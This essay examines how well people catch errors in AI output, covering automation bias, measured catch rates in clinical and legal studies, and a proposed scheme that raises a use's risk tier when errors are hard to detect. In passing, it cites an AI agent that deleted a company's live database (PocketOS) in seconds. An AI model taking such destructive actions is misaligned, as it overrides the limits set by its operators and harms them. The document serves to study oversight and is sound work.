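The effect also appears outside medicine. Lijo discusses an experiment in which business consultants used AI on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Lijo points out that this doesn't prove the consultants trusted the AI too much, since people with little at stake in an experiment may sensibly decide not to check much.

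### Which errors get past reviewers

Because the studies differ so much in design, the figures below support only rough comparisons.

| Kind of error | Example | How many reviewers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Additions to children's discharge documents (Yesil) | 18 of 22 errors |
| Wrong fact | Wrongly expanded abbreviations in the same documents | 6 of 22 errors |
| Wrong fact | Misspelled drug name or outdated vaccine advice (Medical Economics) | At most 7 of 20 doctors for each |
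| Omission | Missed diabetic emergency in a reply to a patient (Medical Economics) | 5 of 20 doctors |
| Wrong judgement | Wrong category for a mammogram (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Correct ratings in 19.8% to 45.5% of cases, depending on experience |
| Bias across cases | The health-cost algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs | Doctors corrected only a small part |

The last row comes from the real hospitals that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because none of these experiments planted that kind of bias. An experiment that did would need to give each reviewer many cases and measure patterns in their decisions instead of single corrections.

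*For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools for dentistry and wider health care, also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms patients had reported. A clinic could show these categories as headings beside the draft on screen, so that a missing item would appear as a blank.

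### Experience, time and warnings

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than twice the share among inexperienced radiologists. They still rated more than half of these images incorrectly, compared with fewer than one in five when the suggestion was correct.

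None of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had, so they can't show how much difference time pressure makes. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is generous compared with a busy clinic, so hurry is unlikely to be the only reason people accept wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. This would make errors that are hard to notice more dangerous, because reviewers would also look for them less.

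The same review found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. These findings add to the doubts about the FDA's test for clinical software.

There is less evidence on whether warnings help. All the doctors in the Pakistan study had received the training, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. The training didn't make them immune to automation bias. Being aware of the bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, may not either.

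A more useful warning would give reviewers the tool's error rate. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, a reviewer given the true error rate checked more when it was higher, although it switched between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing. Lijo's model also suggests that an exaggerated warning does less damage than false reassurance. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of drafts, and each check and each missed defect takes as much time as in Lijo's earlier example. A worker who believes the AI errs a tenth as often loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost to missed defects. One who believes it errs ten times as often wastes about 7 minutes on extra checking.

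### Where review works

Human review has worked well on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in them from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often turn a sentence into nonsense, which may be why reviewers find so many of them. But in a simulation with AI scribes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

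Six emergency doctors at a South Korean hospital also did well. They wrote discharge notes for 50 patients by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same patients. Independent doctors scored the notes from 1 to 5. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the edited AI notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on completeness (4.23 against 4.03), correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85).

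In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of the 50 AI drafts found one fabrication: a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but most were probably unimportant, because the doctors had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 corresponding handwritten notes.

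The strongest evidence against blind acceptance comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps with the move from a primary-care doctor to a specialist. If specialists had copied PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who didn't have them. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The specialists seem to have made their own judgments. However, the trial doesn't show how many errors they caught, because the notes would also look alike if PreA's assessments had mostly repeated what the specialists already knew.

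### Designs that help

Researchers at NYU Langone Health tested AI summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Residents, doctors still in training, edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of summaries written by doctors. But the senior doctors who read the summaries afterwards found more errors in the ones AI had drafted. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital then linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from.

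The theoretical case for such links is good. In Lijo's earlier example, reviewers miss about 85 defects per 10,000 drafts. If links halve the average time to find a defect, from 5 minutes to 2.5, reviewers miss about 42. Checking time also falls, from about 12 minutes per draft to 8 for an AI that errs in 10% of drafts. But NYU Langone has not yet reported whether its links raise the catch rate. Like the links in Microsoft's licensing tool, they also can't reveal omissions.

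Reviewers should be less swayed by an AI's judgement if they record their own before seeing it, because they then have something to compare it with. The South Korean doctors had in effect done this. They wrote their own notes on the same patients, took a break of only an hour, and then saw the drafts, which may be one reason they caught the invented splint. But a doctor who has already written the note hardly needs a draft, so this safeguard makes more sense for a short answer, such as a diagnosis or a decision to interview someone.

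The senior doctors at NYU Langone acted as second readers and found errors that the residents had left in. A second reader helps less when both readers are likely to miss the same errors. If two doctors each independently catch 27% of wrong abbreviations, together they catch about 47%. But the second review doesn't help if both doctors miss an error because the original abbreviation is no longer visible.

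Software can also check a person's work for errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test on 800 consecutive reports, which contained 117 real errors, most often omissions. Only 56.5% of the AI's alerts were correct, but AI-assisted review was faster than proofreading by people alone, partly because a reader can dismiss many false alarms at a glance.

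People may stop reading whatever the software doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates this for food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged every detectable error and staff reviewed only its flags, 21 jurisdictions reached the target, compared with 25 when weaker flagging was combined with ordinary review. The simulation uses assumptions, not measurements, of how well people correct errors, but a mediocre tool combined with ordinary review may well be safer than an excellent tool when staff review only its flags.

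### What changes as models improve

Experimenters use high error rates because studying low ones takes many more reviews. In the patient-message simulation, 20 doctors reviewed 18 drafts each and faced 80 errors in total. If only 1% of the drafts had been wrong, they would have faced about four. Biro and colleagues suspect that even in their simulation, the many error-free drafts made the doctors less vigilant. Catch rates could be lower in everyday work, where errors are rarer, than in the experiments.

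A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) discusses a pilot of AI scribes in which 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 8 in every 1,000 notes entered the record with an uncorrected serious error. The true number may be lower, since doctors may have left some notes unedited because they read them and found nothing wrong.

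An organisation also has to check a lot of AI work before it can show that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no defects. If a missed defect cost ten times as much, it would have to audit nearly 3,600.

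As AI agents improve, their remaining errors tend to become harder to see. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would have noticed at once. Two agents copied formulas for a five-dimensional space from a published paper, although the problem had four dimensions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems when it could search the web, and its errors were subtler. In one, it took the starting data from a relevant paper instead of from the question, and a physicist who recognised the paper might have found those numbers reassuring.

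### When the reviewer is wrong

The best agent in that test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong because they didn't match the solutions from the physicists who had contributed the problems. When they checked with the physicists, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the physicists corrected them, all of the disputed answers from Astra proved to be right.

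The researchers found those mistakes because the answers disagreed and somebody investigated. If Astra had made the same mistake as a physicist, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

A reviewer who disagrees with a very accurate system should not assume that the system is wrong. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of cases and an expert independently errs in 5%, and they never give the same wrong answer. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree in about 69. The AI will be right in 49 of those, the expert in 19, and neither in one. An expert who always overruled the AI would catch all 20 of its errors but would raise the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 50.

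A catch rate should therefore be reported with the share of correct outputs that reviewers make worse. For example, the South Korean doctors' edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the AI drafts they started from (4.23 versus 4.34), although some of what the doctors cut may have been clutter.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and took 519 seconds per case, while those without it scored 74% and took 565 seconds. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have rejected some good advice or never asked for it.

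These results don't justify removing the reviewer. Written cases and physics problems give the AI everything it needs, but a doctor at the bedside may also know that the patient is confused or that someone mislabelled a sample. Chandra and colleagues also chose problems whose answers are easy to verify, and many decisions have no such answer. But when a reviewer and an accurate AI disagree, it makes sense to look for further evidence, such as a repeat calculation or another test, before deciding which is right.

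### Automatic checks

In some fields, a computer can do the checking. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", a well-known problem in probability. Both solutions come with formal proofs, which a small program can check. The program accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. It applies the same rules to every step, so it is no more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

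The program that checks a formal proof also catches omissions. If the AI leaves out a necessary step, the next step doesn't follow and the program rejects the proof. But a discharge summary with a missing diagnosis still reads normally, so a reviewer may not notice the omission.

AI systems can also review text, but they miss errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably also increase as more systems were pooled.

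Detection rates can vary widely between AI systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two systems that developers had tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers detected less than 3% of the errors in either field. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors. A company that reports only that "an AI checks the output" could be using either kind of system.

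Even when a proof checker verifies a formal proof, a person must still check that the theorem means what people think it means. If its author accidentally includes an assumption that can never be true, any conclusion follows, and the proof checker will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Checking the theorem's statement takes expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Software tests have a similar limit, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

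## Criteria for classifying by detectability, applied to four deployments

The incidents and experiments suggest six questions about how people would notice an error. A regulator or company could use the answers to adjust a tier based on stakes alone. The scheme below is a proposal that no regulator has adopted and nobody has tried on a large set of deployments. Others could reasonably set some of its thresholds differently.

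### Six criteria

An assessor first lists the kinds of error that could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose, a missing document or bias against one group. The assessor then answers the questions for each kind, because a single answer for the whole system would hide differences between them. In the trial of children's discharge documents, for example, doctors caught most errors of one kind and few of another.

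1. Is there something to check the output against before it takes effect? The source has to exist, and the checker has to be able to see it. Nobody can check the Nabla transcripts against the audio, because the company erased it.
2. Does a wrong output look wrong alone, only beside its source, or only across many cases? The bias in the health-cost algorithm showed only across many patients, so doctors who reviewed them one at a time corrected little of it.
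3. Who would notice first, and does that person have a reason to look? The airline's lawyers in *Mata* wanted the other side's brief to fail. A patient whom the sepsis model missed did not know there was a score.
4. Is the time to notice shorter than the time to harm? PocketOS lost its database in about nine seconds.
5. What is the measured catch rate? Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute. Most doctors in the patient-message simulation trusted the AI, although they missed most of the faulty drafts.
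6. Can someone stop the process once they notice the error? Staff at Kenwood High School cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, and the police still came.

An assessor can answer most of these questions by reading the instructions and watching someone use the system for an afternoon, and only the fifth requires a test.

### A rule for combining the answers

The first criterion to apply is the severity of the harm an error could cause. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act already sorts uses by severity first and considers probability afterwards. They give two reasons for preferring this order to multiplying severity by probability. Multiplying can rate an extreme but improbable harm as minimal. Estimating probability also takes a lot of work, so a regulator may want to do it only where the harm would be severe. Both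 reasons apply to detectability, which is one part of probability.

| Tier | Stakes that put a use here | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An error costs people a little time or money | Ordinary care |
| 2 | An error causes a real but limited loss, or the AI plays a minor part in a grave decision | Keep sources and logs, and name someone who can stop the process |
| 3 | The AI directly shapes a decision about someone's health, freedom, livelihood or rights | Duties like those for high-risk systems in the EU, plus a measured catch rate |
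| 4 | None; a use reaches this tier only by moving up | Tier 3 duties, with an independent body running the tests |

The assessor should judge stakes over a year of use, not over one output. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, a harm unlikely in any single interaction can be close to certain across all users over a year, and many slight harms can add up to a serious one.

A use then moves up one tier if any serious kind of error is hard to catch. An error is hard to catch if at least one of these is true:

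- The checker cannot see the source.
- The error shows only across many cases, and nobody compares cases.
- Nobody with a duty or a reason to look will see the output in time.
- The harm would come before anyone could notice.
- The people who would notice cannot stop the process.

One weak link is enough to move a use up a tier, because people need every link in the chain to prevent the harm. A complete transcript, for example, does not help if nobody opens it. Several weak links still move the use up by only one tier, and Tier 1 uses do not move at all, because errors such as miscounted steps do not need an auditor.

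That limit is the main difference between this classification and the scale for generative AI in the OECD catalogue. Under that scale, even family quiz trivia could count as high risk, whereas here it stays in Tier 1. Teams also don't multiply ratings, so a good score for something else cannot offset a grave harm.

A deployer can avoid the move to a higher tier by changing the system so that the error becomes easy to catch, or by testing its reviewers and showing, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. Untested reviewers don't count, and even tested review can't lower a use below the tier set by its stakes.

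An error also counts as hard to catch if a test shows a catch rate clearly below 90%, as in the patient-message simulation, even if the set-up looks fine.

This gives deployers in Tier 2 a reason not to measure. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same incentive, in which a provider that treats unobserved harms as having zero probability benefits from collecting less data. Making the test compulsory from Tier 3 reduces the problem but does not remove it.

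### Measuring a catch rate

The deployer collects real mistakes the tool has made from complaints, corrected drafts and audits by a second reader. A coordinator puts these mistakes into copies of ordinary outputs and mixes the copies into the normal workload, perhaps one in every twenty outputs. Reviewers know tests take place but not when. The coordinator keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any that reviewers miss before the output reaches a patient, a court or a customer.

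A reviewer gets credit only for correcting the planted error, not for other edits to the same draft. The coordinator also counts correct outputs that reviewers make worse.

Suppose reviewers find 26 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 65%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 78%. If the tool makes 1,000 errors of this kind a year, reviewers may miss about 220 to 500 of them. Even 78% is well below 90%, so this result would move the use up a tier.

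Finding all 29 errors would show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors, though not that they catch everything. If their true catch rate were 90%, they would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and any lower rate would make a perfect score even less likely. With 28 errors, the probability would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

Good reviewers can fail a test this short by chance. Passing any of the three tests below demonstrates a catch rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, but a team whose true rate is 95% is more likely to pass the longer ones.

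| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance that a team with a true rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 89 | 4 | 54% |

The 90% standard allows one error in ten to go unnoticed. A regulator might want 99% where a single mistake can kill, and a deployer would have to catch 299 errors in a row to show it. That is impractical in most offices, and redesigning the system would be a better use of the time.

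These figures assume that each planted error is an independent trial. If two people review all 40, the result mostly measures how well those two notice errors, so the coordinator should spread the errors across reviewers from different shifts and levels of experience.

### Ranking job applicants

An employer uses AI to score CVs, and recruiters interview people from the top of the list. In the EU this is a high-risk use whether or not recruiters check the rankings, and the stakes put it in Tier 3 here too.

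A recruiter who opens a CV can see that the tool overlooked a qualification. But recruiters have little reason to open the CV ranked eightieth, and the applicant who sent it never sees the ranking. Bias against a group is even harder to notice because each low score may look reasonable on its own. The use therefore moves up to Tier 4.

Recruiters can't be expected to notice bias as they review CVs, so planting errors among those CVs would not earn the employer any credit for catching it. Someone has to compare shortlisting rates between groups. If the tool shortlists 30% of one group and 25% of another, an auditor who simply compares the two rates needs about 1,250 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer with 200 applicants a year will not have enough data, but a provider that pools data from its customers could. The provider can also test its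 audit by running a deliberately biased version of the tool through it and checking that the audit detects the bias.

Such comparisons may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects closely. The amended Act, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers and deployers process such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It does not require anyone to look for bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, the permission now extends beyond high-risk systems, though legislators rejected a looser test the Commission had proposed.

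The rule matters more for a simpler recruitment tool. The European Commission would exempt software that extracts information from CVs into a searchable database. If the software drops a language certificate, a search for that language will miss the applicant, and the recruiter will not know. The tool starts in Tier 2 because it plays a minor part, and moves up to Tier 3 because the error is hard to catch. Showing applicants the extracted profile before they submit it would return the tool to Tier 2, because the people with the most to lose from an error could then correct it.

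### Drafting discharge summaries

A hospital uses AI to draft discharge summaries, which patients take home and their family doctors read next. Annex III does not list this use, so its EU risk class depends on medical-device law. According to *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, AI devices in class IIa and above count as high-risk. Most devices in class I, and those that hospitals make for themselves, do not. A tool that only drafts text for a doctor to sign may not be a medical device, so it would probably not count as high-risk.

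The stakes suggest placing the tool in Tier 2, because the summary mostly records decisions that doctors have already made. If a pharmacy dispenses drugs directly from the summary, the tool belongs in Tier 3 from the start.

The discharge trial measured how often doctors caught two kinds of error. They found 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, so the interval for the catch rate is roughly 13% to 48%. The expansion hides the ambiguous original, and the reviewers clearly fail the 90% standard, so the tool moves up to Tier 3. Doctors found 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but the interval of about 61% to 93% is too wide for the result to earn the hospital credit or count against it.

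The hospital could return to Tier 2 by telling the tool to leave abbreviations as the doctor wrote them. That would be less convenient for families, who may not know what "BS" means. Printing the original abbreviation in brackets after the expansion might keep the text convenient for them, but the hospital would have to test whether doctors look at the abbreviation.

### Writing code with full tests and staged release

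An AI agent writes code for an appointment-booking website. Automated tests run on every change. The new version then goes to 1% of users for a day, and the company can restore the old one in a minute. Neither of the EU's high-risk lists includes coding agents. A failed booking causes a nuisance or a modest financial loss, so this use belongs in Tier 2 based on its stakes.

The coding deployment stays in its original class because the tests compare the code with its expected behaviour before any user sees it, an obvious fault reaches few people, and an engineer can reverse it. The share of faults the tests catch is also easy to measure through mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately introduce hundreds of small faults into the code and count how many the tests detect.

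Staged release works well only for faults that occur often. Suppose 2,000 bookings pass through the new version on the first day. A fault that spoils one booking in 100 will appear about 20 times. A fault that spoils one in 10,000 has about an 18% chance of appearing at all.

Security holes are harder to notice because the site still works normally, and the first person to find one may be an attacker. If the site stored medical notes or card details, a hole would be serious as well as hard to catch, and the company would need separate security tests to avoid Tier 3. The same applies to an agent that can delete the live database, as at PocketOS, because no test or staged release would catch the command before it did harm.

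### Drafting legal briefs with citations

A law firm uses AI to draft briefs in commercial disputes. The European Commission states that tools for lawyers fall outside Annex III, because a lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. The client can lose money, so the use starts in Tier 2. Drafting for a criminal defence would start in Tier 3, because the client could lose their freedom.

Invented cases and real cases that don't support the argument do not move the deployment into a class for errors that are harder to notice, because both the firm and its opponent can look up each citation and read the case.

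The dangerous error is when the tool misses a precedent that would have won the case. The brief reads well without it, the opponent will not mention it, and the client has no way to know it is missing. The use stays in Tier 2 if a lawyer does the research and the tool only writes it up. If the firm also relies on the tool for research, the use moves up to Tier 3, unless the firm can show that a second, independent search usually finds what the first one missed.

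| Deployment | Probable EU class | Tier from stakes | Serious error that is hardest to catch | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | 3 | Bias across applicants | 4 |
| Drafting discharge summaries | Probably not high-risk | 2 | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 3 |
| Writing code for a booking site | Not high-risk | 2 | Rare faults, though an engineer can reverse them | 2 |
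| Drafting commercial briefs | Not high-risk | 2 | A helpful precedent that the tool missed | 2, or 3 if the tool also does the research |

The rule gives the same classification as the EU's use-based tiers for code and part of the legal work. The two differ most on discharge summaries, where people read every output but still miss most errors of one kind.

### Objections

Companies would object that they could not predict their tier, because they do not know before the first sale how each customer will work. Dividing the questions between provider and customer would partly address this. The provider knows whether the tool keeps its source, what its typical errors look like and whether a customer can undo an action, while the customer knows who reads the output and who can stop the process. EU law already provides a basis for this division, because the European Commission counts the conditions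 of use that a provider describes as part of the system's intended purpose. A provider could specify that the source must stay on screen, and a customer that hid it would be responsible for the result.

But the objection is valid against using the whole rule as a legal test today. People can disagree about which errors are "serious" and who has "a reason to look", much as the radiotherapy staff disagreed about detection scores. A company should not face a fine over such a judgement. Legislators could safely adopt only the factual questions, such as whether the source still exists when someone needs it.

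Under this rule, a company gains nothing by adding a token reviewer, because untested review earns no credit. It could still cheat on the test by planting easy errors such as spelling mistakes, warning its staff, or repeating the test until it passed. Reviewers who catch 88% of errors have about a 2.5% chance of finding all 29 in one test, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "risk hacking" and expect it wherever providers choose how to quantify their own risk. Companies should therefore have to announce each test in advance and report every result. Even then, a test that a company designs and runs itself is weak evidence, so an outsider should at least choose the errors.

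The argument that testing is too burdensome is strongest for small deployers, mainly because they produce so few outputs. If one in twenty summaries carries a planted error, a hospital that produces 400 summaries a week can complete a test with 29 errors in a week and a half, while a clinic that produces 20 a week needs 29 weeks, and longer if it tests several kinds of error. Staff time is a smaller obstacle. If each planted error takes ten minutes to prepare and the output takes five to review, the test takes a little over seven hours, which most clinics could spare.

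The European Union has already responded to complaints about cost by amending the AI Act, citing a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason. Smaller companies may now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the quality-management rules take a provider's size into account without lowering the required level of protection.

However, shorter paperwork does not give small deployers more summaries to test. They could pool their results, but an average across 30 clinics may hide one where nobody reads the drafts. They usually do better to change the design, as with the abbreviations, and skip the measurement. Where no such change exists, the rule would unfairly place heavier duties on a small clinic than on a large hospital with the same tool and equally careful staff, and it has no good remedy for this.

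Planted errors may also differ from the ones a system makes. People plant the mistakes they can imagine, and reviewers may learn to recognize their style. Reusing the system's past errors helps, but this leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In a second method, which requires no planted errors, two people review the same outputs independently. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors appear in both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 30. Together the reviewers found 25 and missed about five. If both tend to find the same easy errors, the true total is higher than this estimate, which also leaves out errors that neither reviewer could detect.

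So this objection applies only to good scores. A good score shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of error in the test, so the rule should give no credit for any other kind. A poor score is still convincing evidence that reviewers miss errors.

Ratings also go out of date. A new version of a model may stop making the errors that reviewers have learned to catch and start making others. It may also make fewer errors overall, which could lead people to check less. The answers about sources, timing and the power to stop depend mostly on how the office works, so they may last for years. The catch rate applies only to one version of the tool and one group of reviewers, so it should expire when either changes substantially, or after a year if neither does.

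This objection nearly rules out one-off certificates for a provider that updates its model every month. The clinic that needs 29 weeks for a test would never have a current result. A large deployer can plant a few errors every week and track the trend, but a small one again has to rely on design.

### Routes into existing rules

The European Commission could add uses with hidden errors to Annex III, within the limits set by *Article 7* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Court transcription would be a good candidate. The Commission places speech-to-text software for hearings outside the high-risk tier, but accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights. A new entry could cover court transcription unless the recording remains available to both parties.

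The European Commission would need evidence that the risk is high enough, but hidden errors produce few complaints. Results from planted errors could provide that evidence, and the Commission could consider them in the annual review of Annex III described in its draft guidelines. Adding detectability to the criteria in Article 7 would take a new law, because the Commission can amend Annex III but not the criteria. Legislators amended Article 6 in July 2026 but did not change Article 7.

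The exemptions in Article 6(3) are harder to tighten than to loosen. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows the Commission to add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Commission must delete a condition if similar evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. For the benefits office that lost a claimant's letter, the sensible change would be to exempt filing tools only if they show every document received and where it went. A provider could argue that the power to modify exists to exempt harmless systems, not to narrow an exemption. Deleting the exemption would be easier to defend legally but would also bring thousands of harmless tools under the high-risk rules.

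A quicker route is for the Commission to add a visible list of documents to the conditions in its visa-file example before it finalizes the draft guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but providers and authorities will read them first.

Technical standards may matter more. According to the European Parliament, a system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, which is a strong incentive to follow them. Most of these standards were still in development in October 2026, so drafters could add a test with planted errors to the one on human oversight.

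Regulators in particular sectors can be more specific because they know which errors matter. The FDA could specify when developers of clinical software must run usability tests, and require those tests to include some wrong recommendations. Bank supervisors could ask for a higher rating when a bank cannot learn of a model's mistakes from later outcomes, as when it wrongly refuses an applicant.

Companies need no one's permission to change their own review forms. An employee without specialist knowledge could answer four questions:

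- Will the person who relies on the output also see everything the AI worked from?
- Will that material still exist when someone complains?
- Will the person affected be able to see the output before it takes effect?
- Can someone undo the result an hour later?

If an employee answered "no" to a question, a specialist would assess the product against the six criteria. Even an employee who thought of the benefits office's filing tool as a mail sorter would have to answer "no" to the first question.
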